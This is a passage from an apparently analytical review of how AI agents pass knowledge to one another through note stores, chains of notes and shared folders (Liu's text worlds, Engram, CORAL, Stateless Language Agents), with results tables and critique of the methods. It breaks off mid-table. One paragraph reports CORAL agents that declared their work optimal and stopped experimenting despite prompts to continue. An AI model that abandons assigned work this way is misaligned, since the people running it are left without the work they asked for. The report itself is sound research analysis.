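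The comparison with self-rewriting agents is uneven in other ways too. Both rivals were designed to start from a simple agent, to leave room for improvement, and the appendix on changes to the rivals mentions no stronger starting point. The forum agents used commercial toolkits from the first generation. The original experiments also gave the rivals at least 80 rounds of rewriting, compared with ten generations here. But the rivals' agents had up to an hour per task, twice the forum agents' limit.

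Feedback also differed. In the rerun, the part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that proposes changes received only a pass-or-fail result for each task, while the forum agents on Polyglot could see test output. On the ARC puzzles, agents worked without feedback, but later agents could see in the attempt table that earlier answers had failed. For SWE-bench Pro, the appendices describe one setting that withholds the names of tests and another that can show agents which tests are failing, but don't specify which setting produced the scores.

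Wang, Yoon and colleagues also tested two methods that refine a single prompt, GEPA and OpenEvolve, and gave each a budget of about what the forum system had spent. GEPA reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 36% on Polyglot, and OpenEvolve reached 54% and 46%, both well below the forum system's 86.7% and 68.0%. Comparing systems at equal spending is fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of generations, but it does not equalize the number of tries at each task. GEPA also had no access to the Polyglot test output when revising its prompt.

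The ARC-AGI-2 score of 82.7% should not be compared with results on the benchmark's evaluation set. The 50 puzzles came from a set of 1,000, which matches the benchmark's public training set. According to the benchmark's repository, *ARC AGI 2*, that set combines puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 with new ones, and a separate set of 120 evaluation puzzles is used to measure final performance. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes the training puzzles as ranging from very easy to very difficult. Three of the 50 puzzles, including the rectangle puzzle described above, were also among the 50 for ARC-AGI-1. This doesn't favour either system, since both faced the same puzzles.

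### Twenty tasks that both models had failed

The best evidence for reusable lessons comes from a test on new tasks, in which each agent had one session per task. Wang and colleagues froze the store after ten generations. The candidate tasks were 80 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from a different part of the benchmark and the 175 Polyglot exercises they had not yet used. GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 each tried every task once without a store. The experimenters then randomly picked 20 tasks per benchmark from those that both models had failed.

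Both models then tried the 20 tasks again in three fresh runs, with no store, with the store that GPT-5.4-mini agents had built, and with the store that Haiku agents had built. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the average number out of 20 in brackets.

| Benchmark and model | No store | Store built by GPT-5.4-mini | Store built by Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, GPT-5.4-mini | 8.3% (1.7) | 20.0% (4.0) | 11.7% (2.3) |
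| Polyglot, Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% (0.7) | 11.7% (2.3) | 11.7% (2.3) |
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4-mini | 23.3% (4.7) | 43.3% (8.7) | 38.3% (7.7) |
| ARC-AGI-1, Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% (2.7) | 28.3% (5.7) | 23.3% (4.7) |

Every score went up with a store. The largest gain on Polyglot was from 8.3% to 20.0%, or from 5 to 12 successes in 60 attempts. The largest on ARC-AGI-1 was from 23.3% to 43.3%, or from 14 to 26 successes in 60 attempts. If all 60 attempts were independent, the ARC gain would be unlikely to come from chance alone and the Polyglot gain would be borderline. But each set of 60 consists of three runs on the same 20 tasks, so it provides less information than 60 separate tasks would. The paper's standard deviations measure how much the runs varied on these 20 tasks, and the result could have been different with another 20. The eight gains are also not independent evidence, because they share tasks,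 baselines and stores.

Choosing tasks that both models had failed does not by itself favour the store, because the selection used separate runs. Luck in those runs should affect the later scores equally with and without a store. GPT-5.4-mini solved 23.3% of the ARC puzzles on a plain retry without a store, after failing all of them the first time. The agents in the main experiment got up to nine such retries.

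The test left out tasks the models had solved on their first try. A store can't improve results on those tasks, so the average gain over a whole benchmark would probably be smaller. A store can also mislead an agent on a task it would otherwise have solved, which this test could hardly detect. XferAgent's stores added only 4 points on new questions not selected for difficulty.

Seven of the 20 Polyglot tasks were exercises that the agents building the store had already worked on in another programming language. An agent that remembers how to parse a certain file format in Python has a head start on the same task in Java. The average gain was at most 2.3 exercises, so those seven could account for all of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say the ARC puzzles have no similar problem.

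Agents with a store also got help from another model call, which read the task and the frozen store before each attempt and wrote a short memo with relevant lessons and a suggested plan. The call was not allowed to solve the task, but for Polyglot its plan had to begin with reading the starter file and test stubs to confirm exactly what the program should accept and return. That advice came from the experimenters and would be useful even with an empty store. Wang and colleagues do not report a test that gave the same call an empty or unrelated store, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the lessons.

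### Passing the store to another model

The forum process worked with both models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini agents solved more tasks than Haiku agents on all four 50-task benchmarks, at lower cost, and reached 93.3% on ARC-AGI-1. In the held-out test, each model also benefited from the other's store. Haiku agents solved 28.3% of the ARC puzzles with GPT-5.4-mini's store and 23.3% with their own. Plain-text lessons can therefore help a model that did not write them, although the memo and the small sample also limit this result.

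GPT-5.4-mini's store did better than Haiku's in three of the four comparisons and tied with it for Haiku agents on Polyglot, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it was better in every case. In two of those three comparisons, the difference was only three successes in 60 attempts. GPT-5.4-mini's 38.3% score on ARC with Haiku's store is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points across three runs.

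Wang and colleagues argue that notes are easier to transfer than improvements built into an agent, but their held-out test included only agents with and without the store. Rewritten agents also transfer. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best agent from a Darwin Gödel Machine run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 software tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent on the same new model. An agent developed on those software tasks also raised the score on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, from 14.2% to 28.9%. To find out which kind of improvement transfers better, someone would have to test both kinds of agent on the same new tasks.

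## Notes handed down a chain of agents

In the forum experiments, a finding could pass through a post, a discussion and a distilled bundle before another agent read it, and the results do not show how much information each rewriting lost. Measuring that loss requires knowing what an agent should have written down, which is rarely possible on real tasks. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building 56 small text games, called worlds, whose rules form a known list of facts. Agents played each world in a chain, each leaving a short note for the next.

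### A world with hidden rules

An agent plays a world one life at a time. During a life, it reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the resulting screen. The life ends when the agent runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops everything, or reaches the goal. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is. A row of five marks on the screen shows its progress. The fifth mark is the goal, and the score for a life is the highest mark reached.

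In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation and earns one mark. The second completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move since the operation started. If three moves go by without a correct completion, everything stops. Four completions earn the remaining marks. An agent without the rules can only watch the lamps and try to infer which moves earned a mark or ended a life.

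Every world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts, starting values and winning moves. Successive lives use different versions, and replaying the winning moves from one version wins another at most 5% of the time. A note therefore helps only if it contains something true of every version. This rules out the copied answers that complicate the repeated-pass experiments. The names on screen are made-up words, so the models can't have learned about the worlds in training.

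Each world also has a designer's note that states all its rules in at most 300 characters, or roughly 50 words. Liu included a world only if a reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, usually won with this note and rarely won without it. Across the 56 worlds, the model won 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without. A short note can therefore hold everything an agent needs, and a low score mostly reflects missing knowledge rather than poor play.

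### Six conditions

Liu compared six conditions. The letters stand for the average scores.

| Condition | What the agent has when it plays | What the writer of each note can read |
|---|---|---|
| No information (S) | Nothing | No notes |
| Designer's note (O) | A correct statement of the rules | No notes |
| Chain of notes (R) | The last agent's note | The previous note and the writer's own life |
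| Notes written from the record (C) | The last agent's note | The same, plus the full record of every earlier life |
| Record passed on (F) | The full record of every earlier life | No notes |
| One agent (M) | Everything it has seen and written in earlier lives | No notes |

The first two conditions each consist of a single life. The other four run for eight lives, with a new agent for each life except in the last condition. These four use the same versions in the same order, and their scores are averages over lives five to eight. Both the agents' and the designer's notes are limited to 300 characters.

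| Model | No information (S) | Chain of notes (R) | One agent (M) | Share of learning lost | Lives one agent needs to match the chain's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
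| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

The notes helped. With GPT-6.1 Sol, agents late in the chain averaged 3.77 marks, compared with 1.96 for agents with no information. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because Liu scored each life separately and each agent in the chain played only once. Scores in the chains were still rising at the eighth life, so later notes were adding to earlier ones. These results are better evidence of accumulation than the repeated passes or the forum runs.

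But knowledge accumulated more slowly in the chain than in a single agent. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. The share of learning lost, (M − R)/(M − S), is the fraction of a single agent's gain from experience that the chain did not achieve. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 26% (0.64/2.45). Every model scored at least 4.61 with the designer's note, so even the weakest could act on the rules when given them.

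### Where the loss arises

The chain of notes differs from the single agent in three ways. The agent changes after every life, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each note is based on an earlier note. The two intermediate conditions separate these effects:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The first term is the cost of changing the agent, the second the cost of compressing the record once, and the third the cost of compressing repeatedly. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores were R = 1.65, C = 3.47, F = 4.29 and M = 4.24. The total loss was 2.59 marks:

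$$2.59 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss. Repeated compression accounted for 1.82 of the 2.59 marks, or 70%. The next table gives the same breakdown for three models, each on its own ten worst worlds.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
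| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

For GPT-6 Astra, writing from the record recovered 82% of the loss. That figure slightly overstates the benefit, because fresh Astra agents with the full record did better than the single agent. With those fresh agents as the baseline, repeated compression explains 60% of the gap. For GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated compression explains only 40% of the loss, and a single compression caused slightly more of it. Terra was apparently worse at finding the rules in a long record.

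Liu picked these worlds because they had the largest measured loss, but each measurement came from only three chains. Some of those chains were probably unlucky, so a fresh set would tend to score higher even with ordinary notes, and the 1.82 is likely an overestimate. A check on all 56 worlds avoids this problem. There, writing from the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost (61%). On 29 worlds, GPT-6 Astra regained 0.45 of the 0.54 marks it had lost. Repeated compression therefore seems to be the main cause of the loss for the two strongest models.

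### Rules that take several lives to see

A theoretical result helps explain why rewriting is so costly. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) considers a chain of learners who each see a little evidence, $d_g$, and pass on a complete set of beliefs, meaning a probability for every possible explanation θ. Each learner starts from the beliefs it receives and updates them:

$$P(\theta \mid d_1,\dots,d_g) \propto P(d_g \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid d_1,\dots,d_{g-1})$$

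The last learner then believes exactly what one learner with all the evidence would believe. Notes usually carry much less than a full set of beliefs. Suppose an agent sees a life end suddenly and gives three explanations probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, but its note mentions only the first. The next agent rules that explanation out during its own life. With the full set of beliefs, it would put the second explanation at 80%, but with the note alone it has no reason to prefer the second to the third. In the paper's model, a fraction of a bit more or less in what learners communicate can decide whether knowledge keeps growing or levels off.

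The losses across worlds fit this account. Liu grouped the worlds by how soon a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent first reached the goal. The chain lost 0.03 marks on worlds the agent solved within two lives, 0.62 on those it solved in the third or fourth, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never. An agent that can work out a rule in one life only has to write it down. But if the rule takes several lives to see, each agent has a few observations that mean little on their own. It leaves most of them out of its notes, and the next agent can't compare them with what it sees.

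The lamp-and-dial worlds are of the second kind, because an agent sees only a few of the possible lamp settings in one life. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 2.23 marks on them, and at most 0.22 on three of the other types. The weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks on the lamp-and-dial worlds, because even a single agent with full memory learned little there. The weaker models lost most on worlds that the strongest models found easy. A better model may therefore lose marks in the same way on harder problems.

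Liu also had a model check each note against the list of facts. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, notes had 30% of the facts right after the first life and 50% by the fifth, then stopped improving. A correct fact survived into the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. On 12 worlds, including the ten worst, late notes written from the record contained 47% of the facts, compared with 24% for ordinary notes. The writers with the record were partly doing new reasoning, since they could compare lives that no agent in an ordinary chain saw together.

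### Longer notes, other instructions and raw records

Liu tried other ways to improve the notes. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on its ten worst worlds, by the maximum length of the note.

| How the agent wrote the note | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Request to revise the previous note | 1.98 | – | – | – |
| Request for a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
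| Request to mark what it had verified and record what it could not explain | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Plain request, with the full record to read | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

Changing the instructions had little effect, and two of the three lowered the score. Longer notes helped a great deal: at 1,500 characters, about 250 words, ordinary notes recovered 84% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss, more than writing from the record did at 300 characters. Liu attributes this to longer notes having room for observations the writer does not yet understand. Notes of the same length recovered about two-thirds of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and just over a third for GPT-5.6 Terra.

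The 300-character limit is much tighter than a real team would need, so the losses in the main experiment are probably larger than those in practice, at least for strong models. Liu doesn't claim that the losses would be the same size in real work, only that the method can separate the parts of the loss. The worlds are small and artificial, and the admission test excluded those that an agent could easily solve in one life, where chains lose least.

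Liu advises keeping the raw record outside the agents' working context and letting whichever agent writes the next summary read it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) supports this. Agents that kept condensing their records into lessons eventually got worse, and some ended up performing worse than agents with no memory. Raw records, by contrast, stayed useful on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

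In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through 75 tasks and had new agents take over. Each new agent received the partly edited code, either alone or with the first agent's full record, a summary or a structured note. Across three models, the full record reduced the median number of logged actions and results by 57–59%, compared with 20–46% for the summary and the structured note. Agents given the full record also solved the largest share of tasks with all three models, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points over the better kind of note. Each task was handed over only once, so the experiment can't show the effect of rewriting notes repeatedly.

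Full records become impractical as a store grows. Eight lives of at most 60 moves fit easily into a model's context, but in the software tests, the first prompt with the full record of just one unfinished task had a median of 87,000 characters, against about 10,000 with notes. A team with hundreds of sessions can't show everything to every writer, so it also needs a way to find the relevant parts.

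### What success rates miss

A success rate would have made the loss in the chains look smaller. The rate counts only lives that reach the fifth mark, so an agent that reaches three marks instead of one because of a better note still counts as a failure. For the four weaker models, chains reached the goal in 4–17% of late lives and single agents in 10–27%, a gap of only 6 to 10 percentage points per model. Completion was lower in the chain for every model, so Liu goes a little too far in arguing that a benchmark based on completion alone would have missed the loss.

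Success rates also don't measure wasted effort. In KC and Budathoki's tests, Qwen agents solved 46.4% of tasks with only the code and 51.4% with a summary, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the summary, the median number of logged actions and results fell from 99 to 53. Agents without it often repeated work before reaching the same result. Another reason the solve rate changed so little is that 61 of the 181 interrupted tasks were already solved when the second agent took over, so that agent only had to avoid breaking them.

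### Chains of people

Liu modelled the experiment on one with human players. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each of ten unfamiliar video games, then edited the message they had inherited and passed it on. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did. Later players got further, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six.

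In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. Tessler and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' learning curves. This shows that games that were hard for individuals were also hard for chains, but it does not alone show that the two learned equally fast. The solo players came from an earlier study and restarted from the last level they had reached. Each new player in a chain had to start from the first level, which if anything put the chains at a disadvantage.

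The people in these chains apparently lost less than Liu's agents did, but the tasks differed in ways that favoured them. Every generation played the same levels, so a message could describe a route as well as a rule. Each player had two lives, and could form a guess in the first and test it in the second. People also edited the inherited message instead of starting a new one, so good advice could still be passed on after one player did badly. Editing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since asking GPT-6.1 Sol to do the same raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98. Nobody has yet tested people on Liu's worlds.

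Chains of people do not always do as well as individuals. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, had people combine virtual materials to make tools and, eventually, totem poles. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each. Others worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. The software automatically passed on every successful recipe, yet the returning individuals scored far higher than the chains. By the last session, the individuals needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they had inherited, while the newcomers in the chains needed 8.7. The newcomers had less practice, and they received no record of failed combinations.

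For people, then, changing the player can hurt performance even when the record is good. It didn't hurt the performance of Liu's agents, plausibly because a language model's weights don't change as it plays. An agent on its eighth life has no practised skill beyond what is in its context, and a new agent can read nearly all of that context in the record.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, ran similar games with artificial players that keep a set of candidate rules and use a language model to write and interpret advice. Over ten generations with two lives each, performance rose above the first generation's in all eight games that the players had not already mastered, though in two it sometimes fell back. One of those two games had two workable strategies, and a message that described only one could steer later players away from the other. They did not compare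 these chains with single players given the same total number of lives, so the results do not show how much knowledge the messages lost.

### Engram: research across successive agents

Engram applies a chain of agents to harder practical problems. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built at MIT to design algorithms for computer systems. Agents work one after another on the same problem, each starting with an empty context. Each agent proposes an idea, writes a program, tests it in a simulator and studies the results. When the agent finishes, Engram saves all of the agent's programs, logs and scores in an Archive. The agent also summarizes what it tried and why, its best score, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. This summary goes into a Research Digest, which the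 next agent reads first.

The main test problem was to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Each method had ten runs of up to 100 simulator tests. With OpenAI's o3 model, Engram's best program in each run cost $662 on average, compared with $626 for the best published human design. According to *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a blog post about the project, an earlier agent system called Glia averaged $706, and three systems that repeatedly modify their best programs averaged $719 to $782. Because all the methods had the same limit on tests, this comparison controls for extra attempts better than the forum experiments did.

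Karimi and colleagues also compared Engram with simpler versions of itself.

| Version | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent | $902 |
| One agent that summarizes its older context | $765 |
| Successive agents that pass on only the best program | $700 |
| Engram, with Digest and Archive | $662 |

Starting fresh agents and giving them the best program so far accounted for $202 of the $240 improvement between the first row and the last. But the single agent ran fewer useful experiments before its context filled up, so part of its poor score reflects unused attempts. The Digest and Archive together saved another $38, which roughly halved the remaining distance to the human design. Removing either one made the results slightly worse, and removing the Digest hurt more. The third version was not entirely without a store, because a program's code and comments can also carry knowledge.

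One run shows how the Digest might help. The agents had a program that cost $772. One agent tried to rewrite the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of mathematical optimization, and the cost rose to $1,104. The next attempt also failed. A later agent simplified the formulation and brought the cost down to $644. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* credits the Digest with this improvement because it preserved the reason for trying the approach as well as the bad score.

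The instructions may have contributed to this result. In this run, the task prompt told every agent that the problem required this kind of optimization and gave the expert's cost as a target. The general instructions also told agents not to abandon an optimization approach immediately after a failure, and results got worse when Karimi and colleagues removed the instructions on handling setbacks. Still, Engram did not always need the hint. With a minimal prompt, one o3 run reached $623 using the same kind of optimization, and with GPT-5.2 the system found a different method that averaged $622.

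Engram's lead was smaller on some other problems. On the task of reordering database tables so that a language model could reuse earlier computation, Engram scored 0.721, Glia 0.719 and OpenEvolve, one of the program-modifying systems, 0.714. On six further problems, Engram beat OpenEvolve on four, tied on one and did slightly worse on one, and several of the differences were within the margin of error. Karimi and colleagues tested the simpler versions of Engram only on the data-copying problem, so it is unknown how much the notes helped on the others. Each chain also worked on a single problem, and the researchers never gave a finished Digest to agents facing a new one.

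In practice, Engram passes on both raw history and interpretation, although the blog post recommends passing on interpretation rather than raw history, which sounds like the opposite of Liu's advice. Engram keeps the raw files, and agents look up the parts they need. Each agent also adds its own summary to the Digest without changing earlier ones, so the system avoids the repeated rewriting that caused most of the loss in Liu's chains.

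## Shared files in long optimization runs: CORAL and Stateless Language Agents

Engram's agents take turns, so each one starts with a finished summary of the work so far. In CORAL, several agents work on the same problem at once and exchange findings through shared folders. Each agent decides what to read, write down and try next. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that four such agents set a record on a hard programming task in under five hours. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) reran the system with budgets of up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Some agents built the same features twice, and in one run the agents stopped experimenting.

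### Three folders and three timed prompts

CORAL works on problems that have a verifier but no known best answer, such as making a program run faster. Each agent edits its own copy of the code. When an agent submits a version, CORAL runs the verifier, whose code the agents can't see. CORAL then saves the program, its score and the agent's description of the change in a folder of attempts. A second folder holds notes, and a third holds skills. Every agent can open all three folders, and no agent has a special role.

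A note can be quite detailed. In one task, an agent had to speed up a program on a simulated processor, and the units that calculate with several numbers at once were a bottleneck. The agent moved one calculation to the units that handle single numbers, which cut the running time from 1,187 to 1,181 clock cycles. In its note, the agent explained why this worked, why a similar change elsewhere made the program slower again, and what to try next.

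CORAL also interrupts the agents to make them use the folders. After each evaluation, it prompts the agent to write a note about what it learned. After every ten evaluations, it prompts the agent to synthesize the notes and create reusable skills. If an agent goes five evaluations without improving, CORAL prompts it to study the best attempts and try something fundamentally different. In *Evolve Like Coral*, a blog post about the project, Qu, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe that without such prompts agents become fixated on their own work and share less, but the post gives no figures.

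Each CORAL agent keeps one long conversation. The system saves it at every interruption and reloads it when the agent resumes, so the agent has access to its earlier work through both the folders and its context.

### The kernel record

The record was set on a hiring exercise that Anthropic made public. The task is to speed up a kernel, a short program that does one heavy calculation, on a simulated processor. The score is the number of clock cycles, so lower is better. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles. The best human score in a two-hour interview was about 1,790, and Claude Opus 4.5 set the previous record of 1,363.

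One CORAL agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached its best score of 1,350 cycles after 56 evaluations and 4.6 hours. A team of four agents reached 1,103 cycles in about the same time, 4.5 hours, but took 596 evaluations. Qu and colleagues estimate that a four-agent run costs three to four times as much as a single-agent run.

It is also unclear how many runs these figures represent. Qu and colleagues describe all their results as averages of four trials, but their breakdown of the four-agent result looks like a single run, with 130 to 165 attempts by each agent. The number of runs matters because results on this task vary a lot. When Zhang and colleagues later ran CORAL three times with GPT-5.5, the standard deviation was 134 cycles, more than half the 247-cycle gap between one agent and four.

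In 36% of the team's attempts, an agent started from a program that another agent had written. These attempts set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts and about 5% for the rest, and they account for about two-thirds of the 54 records. Part of this difference is probably because an agent is most likely to switch to another agent's program when that program is the best one available, and improving the best program is the only way to set a record.

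In the kernel run, the agents mostly passed on code. On the other hard task, packing irregular pieces into a grid, they relied more on text. 87% of rounds referred to notes or skills that another agent had written, while 12% of attempts started from another agent's program. A team of four agents covered 84.2% of the grid, and a single agent covered 80.2%.

### Runs without notes, and runs without sharing

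To test the notes and skills, Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from creating any.

| Task | One agent with notes and skills | One agent without them |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (cycles, lower is better) | 1,350 | 1,601 |
| Packing (percent covered) | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| Transaction scheduling (score) | 4,566 | 4,444 |

The agent did worse on all three tasks, and on the kernel task the loss was as large as the gain from adding three more agents. But only one agent was working, so the test does not measure how much a note helps an agent that did not write it. Notes can help the agent that wrote them by preserving details that drop out of a long conversation or by making the agent stop and think.

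A second comparison does bear on sharing, and it is close to the equal-attempts control that the forum experiments lacked. Qu and colleagues compared four sharing agents with the best of four agents that worked separately, and the sharing agents did better on all three tasks. The two arrangements cost roughly the same, but they may have differed in the number of attempts. If each separate agent made 56 evaluations on the kernel, the four would have made 224 in total, compared with the team's 596.

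With a weaker open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, four sharing agents also beat one agent on all 11 of the paper's mathematical and systems problems. The gains ranged from 0.15% to 20.8%, with the largest on copying data between clouds, the kind of problem Engram also addressed. The team had more computation than the single agent, so these results are weaker evidence about sharing than the comparison with four separate agents.

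### An idle run and two features built twice

Qu and colleagues limited most of their runs to about three hours and did not report how many tokens the agents used. Zhang and colleagues gave each system a fixed number of tokens, counting all text the models read, reread or wrote. They also avoided problems that are too easy for a long test. On one popular benchmark, packing 26 circles into a square, four methods had reached almost identical scores by 5 million tokens.

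In one CORAL run on a GPU kernel, the last improvement came after 231 million of a billion tokens. After that, the agents kept declaring their programs optimal and waiting, despite prompts to continue. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, they used no tools, so they ran no experiments. Every restart reloaded the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop, which probably explains why restarting did so little.

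That run was an extreme case. On Anthropic's kernel task, a CORAL run with Claude Opus 4.8 was still improving at 888 million tokens.

Agents that kept working could still waste effort by doing the same work. Zhang and colleagues traced an example from a task that required agents to rewrite libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language. XML names can carry prefixes that stand for longer names, and the library has to check them. Agent A added a check for undeclared prefixes, which raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. Agent B then read the log of attempts and took A's program as its new starting point.

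Both agents chose the same next step, a check for attributes whose names become identical once the prefixes are expanded. A submitted its version and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, without looking at the log again, B submitted a nearly identical version that even gave a helper function the same name. It also scored 8.74.

Both agents noticed the overlap. A recorded it in the shared notes, and B filed its own result as an independent confirmation. Both also chose the same next feature, a set of checks on two reserved prefixes. This time, B posted a note claiming the feature so that the others would leave it alone, but A had last listed the notes before B posted the claim. A built the feature and raised the best score to 9.79, which B's version then tied. Within 13 minutes, both agents had built the same two features, and neither duplicate raised the best score. CORAL still labelled both duplicates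 as improvements because it compared each one with the program it was built from.

An agent can use a note to claim a task only if the other agents read the note before choosing what to do. CORAL prompts agents to write after every evaluation, but nothing makes them check for new claims before starting work.

On another task, writing a compiler for the programming language Lua, an old note proved useful. One agent had added some missing number formats, gained about half a point and written a note about the change. A program that came from a different line of work and lacked the formats later took the lead. More than two hours after the note was posted, another agent searched the old notes for improvements missing from the leading program. It found the number formats, rebuilt them from the note's description and raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01.

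The recovery depended on one agent deciding to search a folder that held over 300 notes by the end of the run. Two other agents then restored the same feature to their own programs, but this did not raise the best score further.

### An Advisor and isolated Workers

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative in which agents keep no conversation and do not browse the store. In Stateless Language Agents, or SLA, a controlling program outside the agents holds every candidate program and its score. Work proceeds in rounds:

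1. The controlling program summarizes recent attempts, the results in each line of research and the state of each Worker.
2. An agent called the Advisor reads this summary, the task and the best program so far, and assigns one experiment to each Worker.
3. Each Worker makes three attempts, with an empty context each time. It sees the task, its assignment, the program it is developing and brief feedback on its last attempt.
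4. A separate verifier scores each attempt, and the controlling program saves the result.

The summary distinguishes ideas whose code ran but did not help from ideas whose code failed, since a code failure is weak evidence of whether the idea was good. A Worker can keep improving its own program even while it performs worse than the best one, which gives new approaches time to develop. If the Advisor gives a Worker a new direction, the Worker starts again from the best program.

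Workers can't read one another's files. If one Worker's result matters to another, the Advisor has to pass it on through an assignment. The Advisor starts each round with a fresh context and a new summary, which the controlling program builds from the saved results. SLA therefore avoids the information loss that comes from summarizing earlier summaries.

In the two runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the Advisor used at most 0.51% of the tokens and accounted for at most 2.3% of the model cost.

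### How SLA compared with CORAL

Zhang and colleagues compared SLA with CORAL and two other systems, EvoX and SwarmResearch. EvoX repeatedly modifies earlier programs and revises its own search strategy. SwarmResearch has a coordinating agent that picks which programs the other agents build on but is instructed not to assign them specific ideas. All four systems used the same models and stopped at the same number of tokens. The table gives their results on Anthropic's kernel task after a billion tokens.

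| System | GPT-5.5, average of three runs (standard deviation) | Claude Opus 4.8, one run |
|---|---|---|
| SLA | 1,112 (9) | 1,039 |
| SwarmResearch | 1,276 (134) | 1,243 |
| EvoX | 1,343 (4) | 1,153 |
| CORAL | 1,350 (134) | 1,130 |

The GPT-5.5 result is the best supported in the paper. SLA's worst run, at 1,122 cycles, beat the best of the nine rival runs, at 1,191. SLA matched SwarmResearch's final average after 68 million tokens, compared with 986 million for SwarmResearch. CORAL's original score of 1,103 is slightly better than SLA's GPT-5.5 average, but it came from a different model that used an unknown number of tokens.

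SLA also finished first on the other eight tasks, but each system ran only once per task, and some of its leads were so small that they could easily be due to chance. On a cryptography problem, SLA scored 59.5 and SwarmResearch 58.0, and on one of three graphics kernels, SLA scored 0.393 and EvoX 0.386.

CORAL came last on the cryptography problem and all three graphics kernels, behind EvoX, which has no shared notes. But CORAL beat EvoX on each of four large software projects. Those projects require many separate features, so a note about a finished feature may be more useful there than on a kernel, where every part of the program affects the rest. The two systems differ in too many other ways for these results to show whether the notes made the difference.

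The comparison is careful in several ways. Zhang and colleagues ran each rival without changing its search method. Fenglu Hong co-wrote both papers, which makes a careless setup of CORAL less likely. For the kernel task, they gave CORAL its own task description, which lists possible optimizations.

Other choices may have favoured SLA. The rerun used CORAL's newer default, which divides the four agents into two groups with only occasional moves between them. In the Lua run, the agent that found the old note could not retrieve its author's program and had to rebuild the feature from the description. Agents in the original kernel run had relied heavily on one another's code, so this restriction may have hurt CORAL's performance. SLA's kernel prompts also included figures on how heavily the program used each part of the processor, and an instruction for the Advisor to check them first. That advice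 is useful for the task whatever the system's design.

Runs that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost, because rereading saved text costs a tenth as much as reading new text. We estimate from the paper's token counts and prices that a billion tokens on the kernel task cost about $1,135 with SLA and $980 with SwarmResearch. This difference is too small to explain SLA's lead on that task.

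### What happened when Workers could read everything

To find out which parts of SLA mattered, Zhang and colleagues saved the state of a run partway through and continued it with different versions of the system. In one version, the Advisor got no summary and had to look through the full history of experiments. In another, every Worker could read that history and the other Workers' current programs. In a third, the Workers chose their own experiments. Each figure is an average of three continuations of 100 million tokens.

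| Version | Kernel, starting from 1,218 cycles | Kernel, starting from 1,197 cycles | XML library, starting from 16.12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
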